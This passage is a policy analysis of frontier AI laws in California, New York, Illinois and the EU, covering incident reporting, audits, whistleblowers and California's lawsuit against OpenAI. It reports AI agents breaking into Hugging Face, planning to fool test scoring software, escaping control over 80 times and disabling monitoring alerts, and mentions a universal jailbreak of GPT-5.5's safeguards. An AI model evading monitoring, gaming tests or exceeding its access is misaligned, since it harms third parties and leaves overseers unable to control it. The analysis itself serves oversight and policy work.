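California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. A company that released a model six weeks before its system card, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now risk a penalty if the model was large enough. Calling the release "experimental", as Google did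 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably wouldn't exempt it, because the only exception is for giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it.

But a developer could comply with a very thin summary that doesn't state how many attempts the model had, which tools it used or how human experts did on the same test. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition leaves out faster AI research, so a developer might never have to report the kind of acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

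SB 53 is stronger where it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models without mentioning this in its list of changes. It would now have to publish a justification if such a change was material. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, because the act lets it choose its own tests and thresholds. The framework must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the company doesn't have to use any.

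Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. After their July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had no right to tell readers even what kind of information had been removed or why. But the rule doesn't require a developer to explain the absence of an awkward result it never put in its summary, because nothing was redacted.

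### Unreleased models and incidents

The public report is due only when a developer releases a model, so OpenAI would never have had to write one for the research model that carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face. For models in internal use, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

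Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. No one has reported such harm from the Hugging Face break-in, so only the fourth kind could apply. It requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents planned to fool the test's scoring software, but it is unclear whether this software counts as a control or as monitoring. Tyler Johnston's view that the state laws would not cover these events is therefore plausible but not certain. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and officials may never hear of one it decides not to report.

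New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but cover the same four kinds of incident, so a developer that thinks an incident doesn't qualify has no deadline for reporting it. The public will see only anonymised totals, starting with a Californian report due from 1 January 2027.

### New York's law and the patchwork objection

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but criticised the bill in a memorandum for lacking specificity. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now have identical requirements for frameworks and model reports.

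The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs most in who enforces it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will receive the reports. The office may write rules that add to what developers must report or publish, including information about what happened after an incident. New York could use this power to make developers report or publish the number of attempts or the human baseline without another law. But the act doesn't let the office inspect a company's records as a bank examiner can.

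Companies often object that they can't follow a different rule in every state. Two law firms disagree about how much the three laws differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard.

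The second description fits the current laws better. A company could write one framework and one model report for all three states, send every incident report within 72 hours, and hire an auditor for Illinois. It would still have to deal with three agencies and pay fees in two states, but that is a modest burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The objection would be much stronger if New York's office and other legislatures started adding conflicting requirements. All three states have tried to limit such conflicts by letting developers meet a designated federal incident-reporting standard instead. Illinois will designate a federal standard only if that standard also requires comparable independent audits.

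### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from developers' own statements of compliance to independent verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on site. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, the developer's internal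 controls, and the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit covers compliance with a company's framework, and a company can comply fully with a weak one. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company decide whether a new model needs outside evaluation. If OpenAI decided against it and recorded the decision properly, an auditor could find nothing wrong even though no outsider had tested the model.

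Still, a compliance audit could settle many of the same questions about dates and records as an embedded evaluator, such as whether staff set the warning level before seeing the score.

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough, or what evidence shows that a model isn't sandbagging, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same test. This is a serious objection to asking auditors whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to asking them whether a company kept its promises, which is most of what Illinois requires. A more immediate danger is that accounting firms will apply familiar checklists and certify paperwork they don't understand. Illinois tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to have experience working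 with experts in frontier model safety, but there are few such experts.

The state may also see less than the auditor. The act entitles the Illinois emergency management agency and the Attorney General to the report with the developer's redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to obtain one some other way. If they can read only the redacted version, they will have trouble judging whether the redactions were justified.

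California also passed two laws in 2026 on the people who check AI developers' work, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help developers find auditors, but it wouldn't show what a good audit of a biology test involves.

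### Stronger powers in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

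Under the code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model. It must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. It must publish only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore learn more about a model's tests than California officials can, though the European public may learn no more than the public in California.

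Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, fine its developer, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be €600 million, or 3%. But the act mostly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it probably wouldn't apply to a research model used only inside the company that developed it.

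### Reporting a flawed test

SB 53 gives employees who report a skipped safety test some legal protection that ordinary whistleblower law might not. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk.

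If a company promises four weeks of biology testing in its framework and managers allow only four days, the company has broken its own framework. That is a violation, so a tester who reports it to the Attorney General is protected. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing, the tester could still point to the system card. If the company called four days of work "extensive" there, the statement might be materially misleading, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

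The hardest case is a weak test that breaks no promise and that the company describes accurately. The tester then has to show reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger, but a weak test mainly leaves people unsure whether the model is dangerous. A tester who has seen the model give alarming answers might meet the standard, but one who only thinks that another month of elicitation could change the score probably wouldn't.

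SB 53's list of permitted recipients excludes journalists, the public and outside evaluators such as METR. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 probably did the kind of work that qualifies for protection, but the law would not protect a conversation with METR or Redwood Research. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would help, because an official may not understand a complaint about elicitation. Staff outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

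SB 53 makes it fairly risky to retaliate against the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court deciding on a temporary order against the company must consider the chilling effect on other staff. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. These requirements meet part of the open letter's second principle.

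Illinois protects the same group but leaves out California's provisions on proof and legal fees. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's protections go furthest, though they are of little use to an engineer employed in San Francisco. Since August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it. It also protects former workers, contractors and sometimes people who go public after officials have failed to act. No US state in the table offers that last protection, which was the most disputed part of the 2024 letter.

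### The voluntary accord and pending bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for companies that ignore it, and KSAT reported that it largely lets them police themselves. Unlike the accord, the Illinois law allows the state to fine a company for not having an auditor.

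Congress had not passed a comparable law by December. The FRONTIER Act was still pending, and Reuters reported in November that some lawmakers proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Auditing the models would go beyond Illinois's audit of compliance. The New York City Council's bills on disclosure, outside approval and rewards for whistleblowers were also pending. California and Illinois bar their cities from imposing such rules on frontier developers, but New York's act does not.

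### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), announced the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. No court has ruled on the claims, and the allegations remain unproved.

The state's first claim is that OpenAI misled the public. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. California brings this claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair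 or fraudulent business practices.

The state's second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

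Neither claim seeks penalties under SB 53, although that law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The older laws are easier for the state to use because it doesn't have to prove that the break-in was a critical safety incident or that OpenAI's assurances concerned a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines. But the penalty is smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, though it could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order on how OpenAI tests models, which would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

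#### The 80 incidents

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that Bonta's announcement said "at least 80". The number comes from OpenAI's reports to the state, and IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face, while others might involve an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have. The number shows that such failures were common, but it is little help in judging how dangerous they were without a list of each incident's date, target and damage.

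The state says it asked for that information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta served a subpoena in September and complains that OpenAI hasn't answered his detailed questions. The complaint says the company responded with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over much more, although a judge might keep sensitive parts sealed.

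#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also cited the technical and independent reports on the break-in, stronger safeguards and the new framework for disclosing incidents. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

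Anthropic's three breaches support the point about other labs. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But competitors having the same problem doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. Reports published after the break-in don't show that earlier assurances were true either. They are more relevant to whether OpenAI still needs a court to make it change.

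The state will have to identify particular statements and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them, which is harder than showing that the safeguards later failed. It also needs to be careful with its complaint about removing safeguards, because a court order that kept them on during every test could make the scores less informative. An order requiring isolation and monitoring would address the danger without that drawback.

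### Disclosures that become evidence

The suit also gives companies a reason to be less candid. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure, in early October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at another lab might reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because companies can be penalized for false statements but usually not for vague ones.

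Disclosure laws could make system cards like the risk warnings in a share prospectus, which list every possible danger but give little information about any of them. This is a strong objection, and OpenAI's lawyers had already reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before any state sued. But even a cautious report is more useful than none, and under voluntary disclosure some releases had no report at all.

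Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every developer to report facts such as the number of attempts and the time spent on testing. Lawyers would then have much less room to replace those facts with general language. Illinois has taken a small step by requiring risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that outsiders can check claims more easily. A rule that gave developers some credit for prompt disclosure when courts set penalties would also help.

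### Government testers and the decision to release

CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release, and developers give them access voluntarily. They have government expertise and fewer commercial ties than private evaluators, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model that worries them.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example from April. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model it had tested on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from using this ability, but AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of bypassing them, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside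 testers had confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model.

Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, acknowledged that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe to release, but objected that the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. He argued that no developer should make that decision alone. The same criticism applies to Astra, which AISI also had too little time to test fully.

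Giving a government body the final decision would create other problems. It would need a standard for "safe enough", which nobody has agreed on yet, and enough staff to avoid delaying every minor update. A government could also block a company's model for political reasons, or approve one to stay ahead of China. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. If a government tester found a serious flaw in a model's safeguards, the developer could not release the model until it had given the same tester the final version and a fixed number of days to retest it. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but officials and the public would know whether the fix had worked.
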